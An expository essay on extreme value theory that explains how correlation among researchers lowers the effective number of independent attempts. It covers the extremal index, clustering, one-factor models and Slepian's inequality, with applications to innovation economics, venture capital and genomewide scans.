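# Correlated researchers and the effective number of independent draws in extreme value theory

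## Research as repeated draws, and the assumption that the draws are independent

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest or smallest of many random quantities, such as the highest flood in a century or the weakest fibre in a thread. It began in the 1920s, when Leonard Tippett, who worked for the British cotton industry, saw that a thread is only as strong as its weakest fibres. He and the statistician Ronald Fisher worked out the laws that such extremes follow. Economists later used the theory to describe research. They treat each research attempt as a random draw whose value measures how good the result is, and they assume that people use only the best result so far. Progress then depends on how many draws researchers make and how often a draw is very good.

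The expected best result depends partly on whether the draws are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about another. Fisher and Tippett assumed independence, as do the standard economic models of research. But researchers read the same papers, learn the same methods and often pursue the same idea, so a thousand of them may make far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

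### The best of n draws

Suppose researchers make n attempts, or draws, with values X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ. Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw has a value of x or less. F is called the marginal distribution because it describes one draw alone, regardless of how the draws relate to each other. Let M be the best of the n values, the record.

The record is at most x exactly when every draw is at most x, so

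P(M ≤ x) = P(X₁ ≤ x and X₂ ≤ x and … and Xₙ ≤ x).

This much holds however the draws are related. The next step needs independence, because only for independent events is the probability that all of them happen equal to the product of their separate probabilities:

P(M ≤ x) = F(x) × F(x) × … × F(x) = F(x)ⁿ.

*Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2020) also attributes the simplification to the joint distribution of all the draws splitting into n identical factors. The formula is exact for any n.

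The chance of finding an exceptional result depends heavily on whether the draws are independent. Suppose only one draw in a thousand produces such a result. A thousand independent draws will include at least one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If all thousand researchers make the same attempt, the probability stays at 0.1%, because the other 999 add nothing. Real fields presumably lie somewhere in between.

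### Three kinds of tail

How much the record gains from extra draws depends on the tail of F, the part of the distribution that holds the rare, very good results. The mean of many independent draws tends to a bell curve if they come from any distribution with finite variance. Similarly, after a suitable shift and change of scale, the distribution of the record, which is the maximum of the draws, approaches one of three shapes if it converges at all. Which shape it approaches depends only on the tail.

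The first shape, the Weibull type, can arise when values have a ceiling. The simplest case is the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Here n random points cut the interval into n + 1 pieces of equal expected length, so the expected gap between the record and the ceiling is 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 draws, the gap is about 0.001 and the expected record is 0.999. Doubling the number of draws roughly halves the gap, but this raises the expected record by only about 0.0005. Majumdar and colleagues note that if values thin out fast enough just below the ceiling, the record follows the Gumbel type instead.

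The Gumbel type covers distributions with thin tails and no upper limit. For an exponential distribution with mean s, the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^(−x/s), and the expected record is s(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is close to s(ln n + 0.577). With 1,000 draws, the expected record is about 7.49s. Doubling the number of draws adds about 0.69s, whether from one thousand to two thousand or from one million to two million. The Gaussian distribution is also of the Gumbel type, but its expected record grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of ln n. The expected best of 1,000 Gaussian draws is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The leading term of the large-n formula, √(2 ln n), gives 3.72, so these limits can be inaccurate at realistic sample sizes.

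Heavy tails lead to the Fréchet type. In a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−α) for any x above 1, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. On average, one draw in n exceeds n^(1/α), and the record grows in proportion to this level. For α = 2 and n = 1,000, the level is about 32, but the expected record is about 56 because an occasional enormous result pulls the average up. Each doubling of the number of draws multiplies the record by 2^(1/α), or 1.41 in this example.

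| Tail | Example | Expected best of 1,000 | Expected best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (Weibull type) | Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Thin (Gumbel type) | Exponential, mean s | 7.49s | 14.39s |
| Heavy (Fréchet type) | Pareto, α = 2 | 56 | 1,772 |

The three cases produce the same number of breakthroughs on average, but the breakthroughs differ in size. If the draws are independent and ties are impossible, each of the first k draws is equally likely to be the best, so the k-th draw sets a record with probability 1/k. A thousand draws therefore produce 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000 records on average, or about 7.49, under any continuous F. The size of a breakthrough depends on the mean excess at the current record, where the mean excess at a level u is the average amount by which draws above u exceed it. For the uniform distribution the mean excess is (1 − u)/2, which shrinks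 as the record rises. For the exponential it is always s, so the expected record after 1,000 draws is about 7.49 times s. For the Pareto it is u/(α − 1), so breakthroughs grow on average as the record rises.

### How economists use the model

Kortum (1997), *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used repeated draws to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly constant over some forty years while the number of people employed in research had risen sharply. An earlier working paper, Kortum (1994), *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, sets out the mechanism. Researchers have ideas at random times, and each idea for making a given product has a quality drawn from a fixed distribution. An idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for that product. Since the k-th idea does so with probability 1/k, the rate of patenting is proportional to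 current research divided by the stock of all past research. When research grows at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too, and the flow of patents levels off.

That result needs no assumption about the tail, but constant productivity growth does. For a constant flow of patents to yield constant percentage growth, the average patent must improve on its predecessor by a constant percentage, and Kortum proves that only a Pareto distribution has this property. Productivity then grows at 1/α times the growth rate of the cumulative number of draws. Most estimates available at the time put 1/α below 0.1, which would mean that doubling the stock of research raises productivity by about 7% at most.

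Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, asks whether growth requires such a particular tail. He proves that for any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the record is about 1/n, apart from a random factor that averages one. The record therefore rises at whatever pace keeps n times that chance stable. With an exponential tail and steady exponential growth in the number of draws, the record rises only linearly, so its percentage growth falls toward zero. But if ideas are combinations of ingredients, N ingredients give 2ᴺ possible recipes. The record then grows with ln(2ᴺ), which is proportional to N, so steady growth in the number of ingredients is enough for steady growth in productivity.

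Kortum's account implies a constant flow of record-breaking ideas and Jones's a rising one, so patent counts can help test them. The United States granted around 40,000 patents to domestic inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which is consistent with Kortum's account. By 2019 the figure was 186,000, or 390,000 with foreign inventors included. Jones takes this rise as support for thin tails, but grants that legal reforms may have changed what a patent is. A separate count of "breakthrough" patents, identified by analysing their text, rose more than twentyfold over the century but was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. The evidence favours thin tails but is not conclusive, and the answer may well differ between fields.

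In venture capital, for example, the tail looks heavy. de Treville, Petty and Wager (2014), in *Economies of Extremes*, studied a firm that evaluated about 700 proposals over eleven years, invested in 35, and turned away another 66 interesting ones because its staff had no time. From the returns on newly listed companies, they estimated a tail equivalent to α = 2.5. Evaluating 9% more proposals should then multiply the portfolio's value by 1.09^0.4, a gain of about 3.5%, or about $5 million on an average portfolio of $151 million. Their calculation assumes that the extra proposals come from the same distribution as the others. The gain also depends on the extra proposals being new draws, because 66 near-copies of proposals already on file would have been worth much less.

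The growth models make the same assumption less visibly. In Kortum's model, ideas arrive one at a time and their quality has a continuous distribution, so no two ideas have exactly the same quality. He chose both assumptions to simplify the analysis, and together they rule out two researchers finding the same thing. Jones allows for duplicated effort through an exponent, so that twice as many researchers evaluate fewer than twice as many new ingredients. But the recipes are still independent draws, even when they share most of their ingredients. Jones notes this gap, leaves it outside the scope of the paper, and expects the results to hold if correlation dies off quickly.

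For the growth rate, that expectation seems right. If dependence makes n draws equivalent to a fixed fraction of n, the record under a Pareto tail grows at the same rate but is lower by a constant factor at any given date. This lower level matters little for a theory of long-run growth. It does matter for arguments that use the number of searchers to predict how much they will have found, such as the argument that competition between many developers keeps AI progress continuous.

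### The effective number of draws

A convenient way to express the loss is the effective number of draws, m: the number of independent draws whose best would typically equal the best of the n dependent draws that researchers actually made. At any level x, m is the solution of

P(M ≤ x) = F(x)ᵐ, or m = ln P(M ≤ x) / ln F(x).

If a thousand researchers form fifty teams of twenty, each team makes a single attempt, and the teams work independently, then m = 50 at every level x. In most cases m varies with x, and one has to define "typically", for instance by requiring the two records to have the same median or the same mean. m cannot fall below 1, since the best of n draws is at least as good as any one of them. It can exceed n if researchers deliberately avoid searching in the same places. Suppose one researcher draws X from the uniform distribution on [0, 1] and a second, who searches the opposite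 end, obtains 1 − X. The expected value of their best result is 3/4, the same as for three independent draws.

An m that is right for the average of a set of results can be badly wrong for the best of them. If every pair among a thousand Gaussian results has a correlation of 0.019, which few people would notice in data, their average is as uncertain as the average of n/(1 + 0.019(n − 1)) independent results, or about 50 for n = 1,000. The best result is much less affected. Each result is the sum of a part common to all, with 1.9% of the variance, and an individual part with the other 98.1%. The common part averages zero, so the expected record is √0.981 times the independent figure of 3.24, or 3.21 standard deviations, which is what about 900 independent draws would give.

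Climate scientists encountered this problem in measurements taken over time. In *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field*, Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues (1999) compare formulas for a series in which values k steps apart have correlation rᵏ. A series of T values is equivalent to T(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent values for estimating its mean, and to T(1 − r²)/(1 + r²) for estimating its variance. With T = 1,000 and r = 0.9, these are about 53 and 105.

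In genetics, a genomewide scan tests hundreds of thousands of genetic markers for a link with a disease, and the researcher looks at the most extreme result, the smallest P-value. Neighbouring markers tend to be inherited together, so the tests are correlated. In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) took 359,491 markers from people in two British control samples and randomly split the people into mock patients and controls. They did this 10,000 times, recording the smallest P-value each time. At the usual 5% error rate, the scan behaved like 227,838 independent tests. An estimator based on the correlations between markers, which works well for detecting structure in a population, gave 33,279, about a seventh as many.

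Dudbridge and Gusnanto's results also give some reason to use m. If the scan is equivalent to a fixed number of independent tests, its smallest P-value follows a known distribution, the counterpart of F(x)ᵐ. They found a close but imperfect fit with an m of 216,457, though they caution that the effective number depends on the threshold and the type of analysis. When dependence fades between distant draws, a tidier theory applies, in which the ratio of m to n tends to a constant called the extremal index. Majumdar and colleagues report that no general theory exists for strong dependence across the whole set of draws, and that researchers work through solvable cases one by one.

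Suppose a thousand researchers are equivalent to fifty independent ones for the purpose of finding the best result. Their best result is then only as good as the best of fifty independent draws would be. A newcomer working independently of them would have a 1 in 51 chance of beating it, compared with 1 in 1,001 if all thousand had been independent. The margin would depend on the tail of the distribution. Whether fifty is a reasonable figure depends on how the researchers resemble one another.

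## Draws that resemble their neighbours: the extremal index and clusters

A researcher's result may depend closely on the work of a few others, such as colleagues in the same group, and hardly at all on everyone else's. When dependence is local in this way and n is large, the best of n draws behaves like the best of θn independent draws, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 called the extremal index.

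Statisticians developed the theory for measurements that arrive in order, such as daily river levels, so a draw's neighbours are the draws just before and after it. They usually assume that the sequence is stationary, meaning a stretch of draws has the same joint distribution wherever it starts. Researchers have no natural order, but it helps to imagine them in a line, with people who do similar work next to each other.

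### Why n draws count as θn

*Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences* (Leadbetter, 1983) gave the general result on how the record behaves when high values can cluster. The result uses a level uₙ so high that only a few of the n draws exceed it. Formally, the expected number of exceedances, n(1 − F(uₙ)), tends to a fixed number τ as n grows. With n = 1,000 and τ = 1, uₙ is the level that one draw in a thousand exceeds. If the draws are independent, the chance that none of them exceeds uₙ is about (1 − τ/n)ⁿ, which tends to e^(−τ), or about 37% for τ = 1.

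For dependent draws, Leadbetter needs a condition called D(uₙ). It requires that, when two groups of draws are separated by a long enough gap, the chance of both staying at or below uₙ is close to the product of their separate chances. The gap may grow with n, but it must become a negligible fraction of n. Draws closer together than this may depend on each other in any way. Distant draws may also be related in other respects, because the condition concerns only whether they stay at or below uₙ.

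Under D(uₙ), if the chance that no draw exceeds uₙ converges, its limit has the form e^(−θτ). To see why, cut the sequence into k equal blocks and ignore a short stretch at the end of each, so that gaps separate the blocks. The ignored draws are too few to matter. By D(uₙ), the chance that the whole sequence stays at or below uₙ is close to the k-th power of the chance that one block does. Let ψ(τ) be the limiting chance for the whole sequence. A block has only 1/k of the draws and so expects τ/k exceedances, which makes its chance close to ψ(τ/k). Therefore

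ψ(τ) = ψ(τ/k)ᵏ for every whole number k.

Since ψ is positive and cannot increase with τ, the only solutions are e^(−θτ) with θ ≥ 0. A block contains an exceedance with probability at most τ/k, so ψ(τ) is at least (1 − τ/k)ᵏ. This bound tends to e^(−τ) as k grows, so θ is at most 1.

For independent draws, F(uₙ)ⁿ tends to e^(−τ), so e^(−θτ) is the limit of F(uₙ)^(θn), the chance that θn independent draws all stay at or below uₙ. The effective number of draws, m, is therefore close to θn, with the same θ for every τ.

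Local dependence also preserves the three limiting types. If the record of n independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, has the limiting distribution G(x), then the record of the dependent draws, shifted and rescaled in the same way, has the limit G(x)^θ. For the Gumbel type, G(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), and the power θ lowers every value by ln(1/θ). For the Fréchet type, G(x) = exp(−x^(−α)), and the power multiplies every value by θ^(1/α). For the Weibull type, it stretches the gap between the record and the ceiling. The curve keeps its shape in each case, so local dependence cannot turn a thin-tailed record into a heavy-tailed one or the reverse.

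Leadbetter's earlier work had used a further condition, D′(uₙ), which rules out bunching. With the sequence again cut into k blocks, D′(uₙ) requires the expected number of pairs of exceedances in the same block to become negligible as k grows. Independent draws satisfy it because they produce about τ²/(2k) such pairs on average. When both conditions hold, θ = 1 and the record has the same limit as if the draws were independent.

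### Shared, copied and inherited ideas

In a preprint of the same paper, Leadbetter (1982) illustrated the theory with a moving maximum. Imagine a row of independent ideas with values Y₁, Y₂, and so on. Researcher i studies ideas i and i + 1 and reports the better of the two, so Xᵢ = max(Yᵢ, Yᵢ₊₁). Each researcher therefore shares one idea with each neighbour. If G is now the distribution of a single idea, a result is at most x only when both ideas are, so F(x) = G(x)². Between them the n researchers study n + 1 ideas, which gives

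P(M ≤ x) = G(x)ⁿ⁺¹ = F(x)^((n+1)/2).

So m is (n + 1)/2 at every level, and θ = 1/2.

Leadbetter reached this value by a method that also works when no exact formula exists. The method assumes that one draw exceeds a high level and adds up the chances that draws a little further along the line exceed it too. If the sum tends to 1 − θ, and three exceedances almost never occur close together, then θ is the extremal index. In the example, a researcher with an outstanding result nearly always owes it to just one of two ideas, and the next researcher in the line shares that idea half the time, so the sum is 1/2. *Some Variations on the Extremal Index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) gives a version in which each draw is the best of three neighbouring values, and θ falls to 1/3.

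If k researchers make every attempt in the same way, n draws contain only n/k different ones, so P(M ≤ x) = F(x)^(n/k) and θ = 1/k. The fifty teams of twenty described earlier therefore have θ = 0.05.

The number of copies may also vary from one idea to the next. Borovkov and Novak (2010), in *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences*, let each value repeat a random number of times, regardless of how high it is. They find that θ is one over the mean number of times a value appears. Suppose researchers try nine ideas in ten once and the tenth 91 times. The mean is then 10 and θ = 0.1, the same as if they had tried every idea ten times. A few very popular ideas can therefore use up most of a field's draws even when the great majority of ideas are tried only once.

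Researchers may also inherit part of an earlier success. Suppose each result is the better of a new idea and the previous result multiplied by a factor ρ below 1. The record can only come from a new idea, because a reduced version never beats the original. In an example that Leadbetter credits to L. de Haan, the new ideas have a heavy tail with α = 1, and θ = 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.9, a thousand draws count as about a hundred. The model is also useful for river flows, and *Extremal properties of max-autoregressive moving average processes for modelling extreme river flows* (2024) derives θ for a more general version with several past values.

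The fraction of draws lost to dependence can grow with n. In another of de Haan's examples, the previous result loses a fixed amount at each step instead of a fixed proportion, so a very large value stays above any given level for a long time, and θ = 0. If the new ideas have a tail exponent of 2, the record grows in proportion to √n, whereas the record of independent draws with the same marginal distribution would grow in proportion to n. The effective number of draws is then of order √n, and dependence slows the record's growth as well as lowering its level. Davis, Mikosch and Zhao (2013), in *Measures of Serial Extremal Dependence and Their Estimation*, remark that many people consider examples with θ = 0 pathological. The mechanism does not seem absurd for research, though, since a bigger breakthrough may well shape more of the work that follows it.

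### Clusters of exceedances

Local dependence makes exceedances arrive in clusters. Leadbetter proved that, at a level with τ expected exceedances, the clusters follow a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently at random, with θτ of them on average. Since τ exceedances fall into θτ clusters, the mean cluster size is 1/θ.

In a thousand draws, an average of ten exceed a level that each draw has a 1% chance of exceeding, whether or not the draws are independent. If they are independent, the chance that none exceeds it is about 0.004%. If θ = 0.1, the exceedances form a single cluster on average, and the chance of no cluster is e^(−1), or about 37%. So the dependent field produces as many excellent results on average as an independent one, but more than a third of the time it produces none. The second-best result is the same as the best when draws are copied exactly, but in general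 it is harder to describe because it depends on the whole distribution of cluster sizes.

The rule that θ is one over the mean cluster size has exceptions. Smith (1988) constructed one in which, as Borovkov and Novak describe it, how long the sequence stays at a value depends on how high the value is. To see how this can break the rule, suppose researchers pursue most ideas of value v only once, but pursue a fraction 1/v of them v + 1 times. The mean number of attempts per idea is 2 for every v, and θ = 1/2. But at very high levels almost every cluster contains a single exceedance, so the limiting distribution of cluster sizes has a mean of 1. An analyst who looked at a modest number of outstanding results would see hardly any duplication and might wrongly conclude that θ = 1. *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index* (2018) gives further exceptions. Robert (2009), in *Inference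 for the Limiting Cluster Size Distribution of Extreme Values*, notes that the rule holds under mild additional assumptions.

Physicists have a rougher way of estimating the effective number of draws. Majumdar and colleagues consider draws whose correlation falls with distance d like e^(−d/ξ), where ξ is the correlation length. They cut N draws into N/ξ blocks of length ξ. The record is the best of the block records, which are nearly independent, so the effective number of draws is N/ξ. With N = 1,000 and ξ = 20, that number is 50. The argument works only if ξ is much smaller than N.

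The block argument gives a good reason why the three limiting types survive, but m need not equal N/ξ. A block's record is the best of twenty draws, so it is usually better than a single draw. The block counts as exactly one draw only if all twenty are identical. In general, m lies between N/ξ and N, and it is sometimes close to N.

### What θ = 0.1 costs

If n = 1,000 and θ = 0.1, the record is about as good as the best of 100 independent draws. How much worse this is than the best of 1,000 independent draws depends on the tail of the distribution.

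| Marginal distribution | Expected best of 1,000 independent draws | Expected best with θ = 0.1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.990 | Gap to the ceiling about ten times as wide |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 3.24 | 2.51 | Loss of 0.73 |
| Exponential, mean s | 7.49s | 5.19s | Loss of about 2.3s |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 56 | 18 | Best value 0.32 times as large |

For the exponential distribution, the loss is s ln 10, or about 2.3s, for any large n. This is 31% of the expected record after a thousand draws but only 16% after a million, so the proportional loss shrinks as the number of draws grows. For the Pareto distribution, the best value is multiplied by 0.1^(1/α), however many draws there are. It would be 0.40 times as large with the α of 2.5 that de Treville and colleagues estimated for venture capital, and at least 0.79 times as large with the values of 1/α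 below 0.1 that Kortum reported for research. For the uniform distribution, the gap below the ceiling becomes ten times as wide but is still less than 0.01, because a hundred draws already come close to the ceiling.

The delay in reaching a given record is the same for every tail. A field with θ = 0.1 needs ten times as many draws to reach that record as a field of independent researchers. If both fields make attempts at the same rate, and their cumulative number of draws doubles every ten years, the correlated field will be about 33 years behind.

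### Correlation without clusters

Correlated draws need not cluster at high levels. In a Gaussian sequence where values k steps apart have correlation 0.9ᵏ, a thousand values are worth only about 53 independent ones for estimating the mean, by the formula that climate scientists use. Yet the sequence has θ = 1, so in the limit the dependence has no effect on the distribution of the largest value. The same is true of any stationary Gaussian sequence whose correlations fade faster than 1/ln k. This requirement is very weak, since 1/ln k is still about 0.07 at a distance of a million draws.

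The reason is that Gaussian draws have no tail dependence. Tail dependence is the chance that one draw is extreme given that another is, defined as the limit of P(Y > x | X > x) as x rises, for two draws X and Y with the same marginal distribution. For a standard Gaussian pair with correlation 0.9, Y equals 0.9X plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.44. If X is exactly x, Y falls short of x by 0.1x on average. This shortfall grows with x while the noise stays the same size, so at a high enough level Y almost never exceeds x. The limit is zero for every Gaussian pair that is not perfectly correlated.

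A heavy marginal tail does not change this by itself. Davis and colleagues point out that tail dependence stays the same under any increasing transformation of the values, so a Gaussian pair transformed to have Pareto marginal distributions would still have no tail dependence. Whether a pair has tail dependence depends on how its extreme results arise.

Buriticá and colleagues give an example in which each value is φ times the previous one plus independent noise. With Gaussian noise, θ = 1. With heavy-tailed noise from a Student distribution with tail exponent α, the absolute values have θ = 1 − |φ|^α. For φ = 0.9 and α = 4 this is 0.34, although the correlations are the same as in the Gaussian case. With Gaussian noise, a very high value usually requires several favourable shocks in a row, and the sequence soon falls back. With heavy-tailed noise, a very high value usually comes from a single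 enormous shock, and the next few values retain 90%, 81% and 73% of it. By analogy, researchers who share many small influences may reach their best results separately, while researchers who all build on one large discovery will probably reach theirs together.

The limit can still mislead at realistic numbers of draws. Suppose X and Y are a Gaussian pair with correlation 0.9. When X exceeds the level that one draw in a thousand exceeds, Y exceeds it too about 44% of the time. At the one-in-a-million level, the chance is still about 26%. These chances limit m through a result of O'Brien that *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (Auld and Papastathopoulos, 2019) builds on. For large n, the record behaves like the best of nθₙ independent draws, where θₙ is the chance that an exceedance is followed by a stretch with no others. If the next draw exceeds the level 44% of the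 time, θₙ is at most 0.56. A thousand of these Gaussian draws are therefore worth at most about 560 independent ones, even though θ = 1 in the limit, and a million are worth at most about 740,000.

So an estimate of θ from moderately good results can be too low for the very best ones, and the limiting θ can be too high for the number of draws researchers will actually make. It is then safer to use the effective number m at the level and sample size of interest than the limiting θ.

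### Estimating θ from data

Most estimators of θ divide the number of clusters by the number of exceedances, but they differ in how they identify a cluster. Suppose six of 1,000 draws exceed a chosen level, at positions 101, 102, 104, 480, 481 and 900.

The blocks estimator divides the sequence into blocks of equal length and counts every block with at least one exceedance as a cluster. Blocks of 100 draws give three clusters and an estimate of 3/6, or 0.5. Blocks of 500 give two clusters and an estimate of 0.33.

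The runs estimator ends a cluster once a chosen number of consecutive draws, called the run length, fall below the level. A run length of five gives three clusters and an estimate of 0.5. A run length of one puts draws 102 and 104 in different clusters, which raises the estimate to 0.67. A run length that is too short can miss the clustering completely. *Extremal Index, Hitting Time Statistics and periodicity* (2010) gives an example in which each draw is the larger of two values that lie two places apart in an independent sequence. High values then typically come in pairs with an ordinary value in between, and θ = 1/2. A run length of one would put the two members of each pair in separate clusters and give an estimate near 1.

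The intervals estimator, which Ferro and Segers devised, avoids this choice by using the waiting times between exceedances. Köhler, Heckens and Guhr (2026), in *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems*, explain the idea. Measure waiting times as multiples of the average wait. At high levels, an exceedance has probability 1 − θ of being followed by another from the same cluster, after a wait that is negligible on this scale. With probability θ the next exceedance belongs to a new cluster, and the wait is exponential with mean 1/θ. The mean wait is then 1 and the mean squared wait is 2/θ, so

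θ = 2 × (mean wait)² / (mean squared wait).

In the example the waits are 1, 2, 376, 1 and 419 draws, and the estimate is about 0.8.

The three methods produce estimates between 0.33 and 0.8 from the same six exceedances. Larger samples help, but the analyst must always compromise on the level, because a high level leaves few exceedances and a lower one brings in draws that are not really extreme. Davis and colleagues applied the blocks estimator to 31,757 five-minute returns on Bank of America shares, using a range of block sizes and levels. They caution that such estimators often have rather large uncertainty.

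The conditions behind the theory can also fail. Köhler and colleagues warn that a series may be uncorrelated over time even though some transformation of it is correlated. The absolute values of financial returns, for example, stay correlated over long periods. If such dependence is persistent enough, D(uₙ) does not hold and the analyst cannot rely on the limiting results.

### What could replace time order for laboratories

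To apply these methods to laboratories, an analyst would need to replace time with a measure of distance between research attempts. The measure might combine shared staff, methods, data and citations. It would have to satisfy a counterpart of D(uₙ), so that whether one attempt reaches a high level is almost independent of whether distant attempts do. Publication dates alone would measure this distance poorly, since unrelated laboratories may publish in the same week and closely related ones may publish years apart.

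The blocks estimator would be the easiest to adapt. The analyst could sort laboratories into groups with few links between them, then divide the number of groups with at least one outstanding result by the total number of outstanding results. For the runs estimator, the analyst could join any two outstanding results within a chosen distance of each other and count the clusters that form. The intervals estimator has no obvious counterpart, because a network of laboratories has no natural "next" result.

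The analyst would also need values that are comparable between laboratories, because all three estimators require every draw to have the same marginal distribution. If one laboratory is better than the rest, it will produce several outstanding results without any copying, and an analyst using these estimators will mistake its ability for dependence.

The degree of clustering could vary between laboratories. Auld and Papastathopoulos keep a common marginal distribution but let the dependence vary along the sequence, and find that the average of the local extremal indices then takes the place of θ. Suppose that 900 of a thousand researchers work in a crowded area with a local index of 0.05, while the other 100 work independently of everyone. The average index is 0.145, so the thousand are equivalent to 145 independent researchers. The crowded 900 contribute only 45 of these, and the 100 independent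 researchers contribute the rest.

If the same influence reaches every laboratory, such as a method or tool they all depend on, even the two least similar laboratories may succeed or fail together. D(uₙ) then fails under any measure of distance, however many laboratories the analyst includes.

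## A method shared by everyone: when dependence does not fade

If everyone uses the same method, no two researchers are far enough apart to be nearly independent, so Leadbetter's condition D(uₙ) fails and extremal index theory no longer applies. The effective number of draws, m, still exists, but it need not be a fixed fraction of n.

### The one-factor model

Suppose the value of researcher i's result is

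Xᵢ = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) eᵢ,

where Z and e₁, …, eₙ are independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Z is the common factor, here the contribution of the shared method, and eᵢ is the researcher's own contribution. The square roots keep the variance of each result at 1, with a share ρ coming from Z and the rest from eᵢ. Any two results have correlation ρ.

Since Z is the same for everyone, it cannot affect who comes first. The best result belongs to the researcher with the largest eᵢ, so the record is

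M = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) max(e₁, …, eₙ).

Z averages zero, so the expected record is √(1 − ρ) times the expected best of n independent draws. For n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, it is 0.707 × 3.24, or 2.29.

Statisticians use the same split when they search for meaningful variables in large data sets. With thousands of candidate variables, the one most correlated with an outcome can seem important by chance. Gong, Zhang and Liu (2017), in *Efficient test-based variable selection for high-dimensional linear models*, work out how large that correlation would be by chance when the candidates are equally correlated with each other. They separate a common part from the individual parts and take the maximum over only the individual parts.

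To find m for large n, use the leading term √(2 ln n) for the best of n independent draws, and set √(2 ln m) equal to √(1 − ρ) × √(2 ln n). Squaring both sides gives ln m = (1 − ρ) ln n, so

m ≈ n^(1−ρ).

With local dependence, doubling the number of researchers doubles m, but here, with ρ = 0.5, doubling m takes about four times as many. Such a field would need about 250,000 researchers to match the expected best of 1,000 independent ones. If its cumulative number of draws doubled every ten years, it would be about 80 years behind an independent field, compared with 33 years for a field with θ = 0.1.

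Sharing a method can also slow long-run growth. An increasing transformation can give the results a Pareto distribution without changing m at any given probability level. The record then grows like n^((1−ρ)/α) instead of n^(1/α), so in Kortum's model ρ = 0.5 would halve the growth rate of productivity. Jones expected his results to survive correlation that dies off quickly, but the correlation from a shared method persists. The calculation assumes that the field keeps the same method forever, since a new method would bring a new draw of Z.

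### Three effective numbers for the same thousand researchers

For n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, the formula n^(1−ρ) gives 32, but it takes about 56 independent draws to match the expected record of 2.29. The formula is too low because it uses only the leading term, and the proportional gap does not close as n grows. For a million researchers, the formula gives 1,000, while matching expected records gives about 2,000. The formula reliably gives only the power of n at which m, the effective number of draws, grows.

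The formula for averages, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives 2. Survey statisticians use it because people in the same household or town tend to give similar answers.

| Correlation ρ | n^(1−ρ) | Matching the expected best | Formula for averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 501 | about 570 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 126 | about 180 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 32 | about 56 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | about 4 | 1.1 |

The survey formula is correct for the average of the results but not for the best of them. In the average of a thousand results, the individual contributions nearly cancel and leave the shared term √ρ Z, which adding researchers does not reduce. The effective number for the average therefore never exceeds 1/ρ. The individual contributions do not cancel in the record, which includes only the largest of them. An analyst who used m = 2 would predict an expected record of 0.56 instead of the correct 2.29, and would wrongly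 conclude that hiring more researchers was pointless.

Physicists use an effective number for sums too. *Global fluctuations in physical systems* (Clusel and Bertin, 2008) describes a rough argument based on estimating how many of the summed variables are "effectively independent". If this number grows without limit as more variables are added, one can reasonably expect the sum to follow a bell curve. In the one-factor model the effective number levels off at 1/ρ, so a skewed Z would give a skewed average however many researchers there were.

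### What a draw of Z means for a field

The researchers make a thousand draws of eᵢ but only one of Z. If the shared method is one standard deviation better than average, the expected record rises from 2.29 to 3.00. If it is one standard deviation worse, the expected record falls to 1.58, and the field would need about 53,000 researchers instead of 1,000 to bring it back to 2.29.

A single value of m cannot describe this risk. The best result from the thousand correlated researchers has a standard deviation of about 0.75, compared with 0.46 for the best of 56 independent draws. There is a 4% chance that none of these researchers finds a value above 1, even though one draw in six exceeds it. For 56 independent draws, the chance is about one in 16,000.

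Good results also bunch together. With ρ = 0.5, the chance that a thousand draws include at least one result at the one-in-a-thousand level is only about 14%, compared with 63% under independence. When such results do occur, there are about seven of them on average. The effective number of independent draws, m, therefore depends on which quantity is matched. It is about 18 when matching the probability of a record below 1, about 155 when matching the probability of reaching the one-in-a-thousand level, and about 62 when matching the median record.

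The median figure holds for any continuous marginal distribution, because increasing transformations map medians to medians. For exponential results with mean s, the shared factor lowers the median record by about 2.8s. For Pareto results with α = 2, it reduces the median record to about a quarter of its value under independence.

A thousand failures with one method are therefore weaker evidence that a problem is very hard than a thousand independent failures would be, because the cause may only be that Z was low.

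### More correlation, a smaller record

Real correlations vary from pair to pair. David Slepian proved a result in 1962 that helps with this. Take two sets of n Gaussian values, all with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that every pair in the first set is at least as correlated as the corresponding pair in the second. Then, for every level x,

P(best of the first set ≤ x) ≥ P(best of the second set ≤ x).

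The record of the more correlated set is stochastically smaller, meaning it is at least as likely to stay below any given level. This gives bounds when the exact pattern of correlation is unknown. If every pair among a thousand Gaussian researchers has a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5, the expected record lies between 2.29 and 2.71, and the effective number of independent draws, m, lies between about 56 and 180.

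Slepian's inequality can fail for values that are not Gaussian. Suppose two researchers each score 0 with probability 0.5, 9 with probability 0.4 and 10 with probability 0.1. If one scores 0, so does the other, but they never both score 10. Their scores have a correlation of 0.995, yet the chance that at least one of them scores 10 is 20%, compared with 19% if they were independent.

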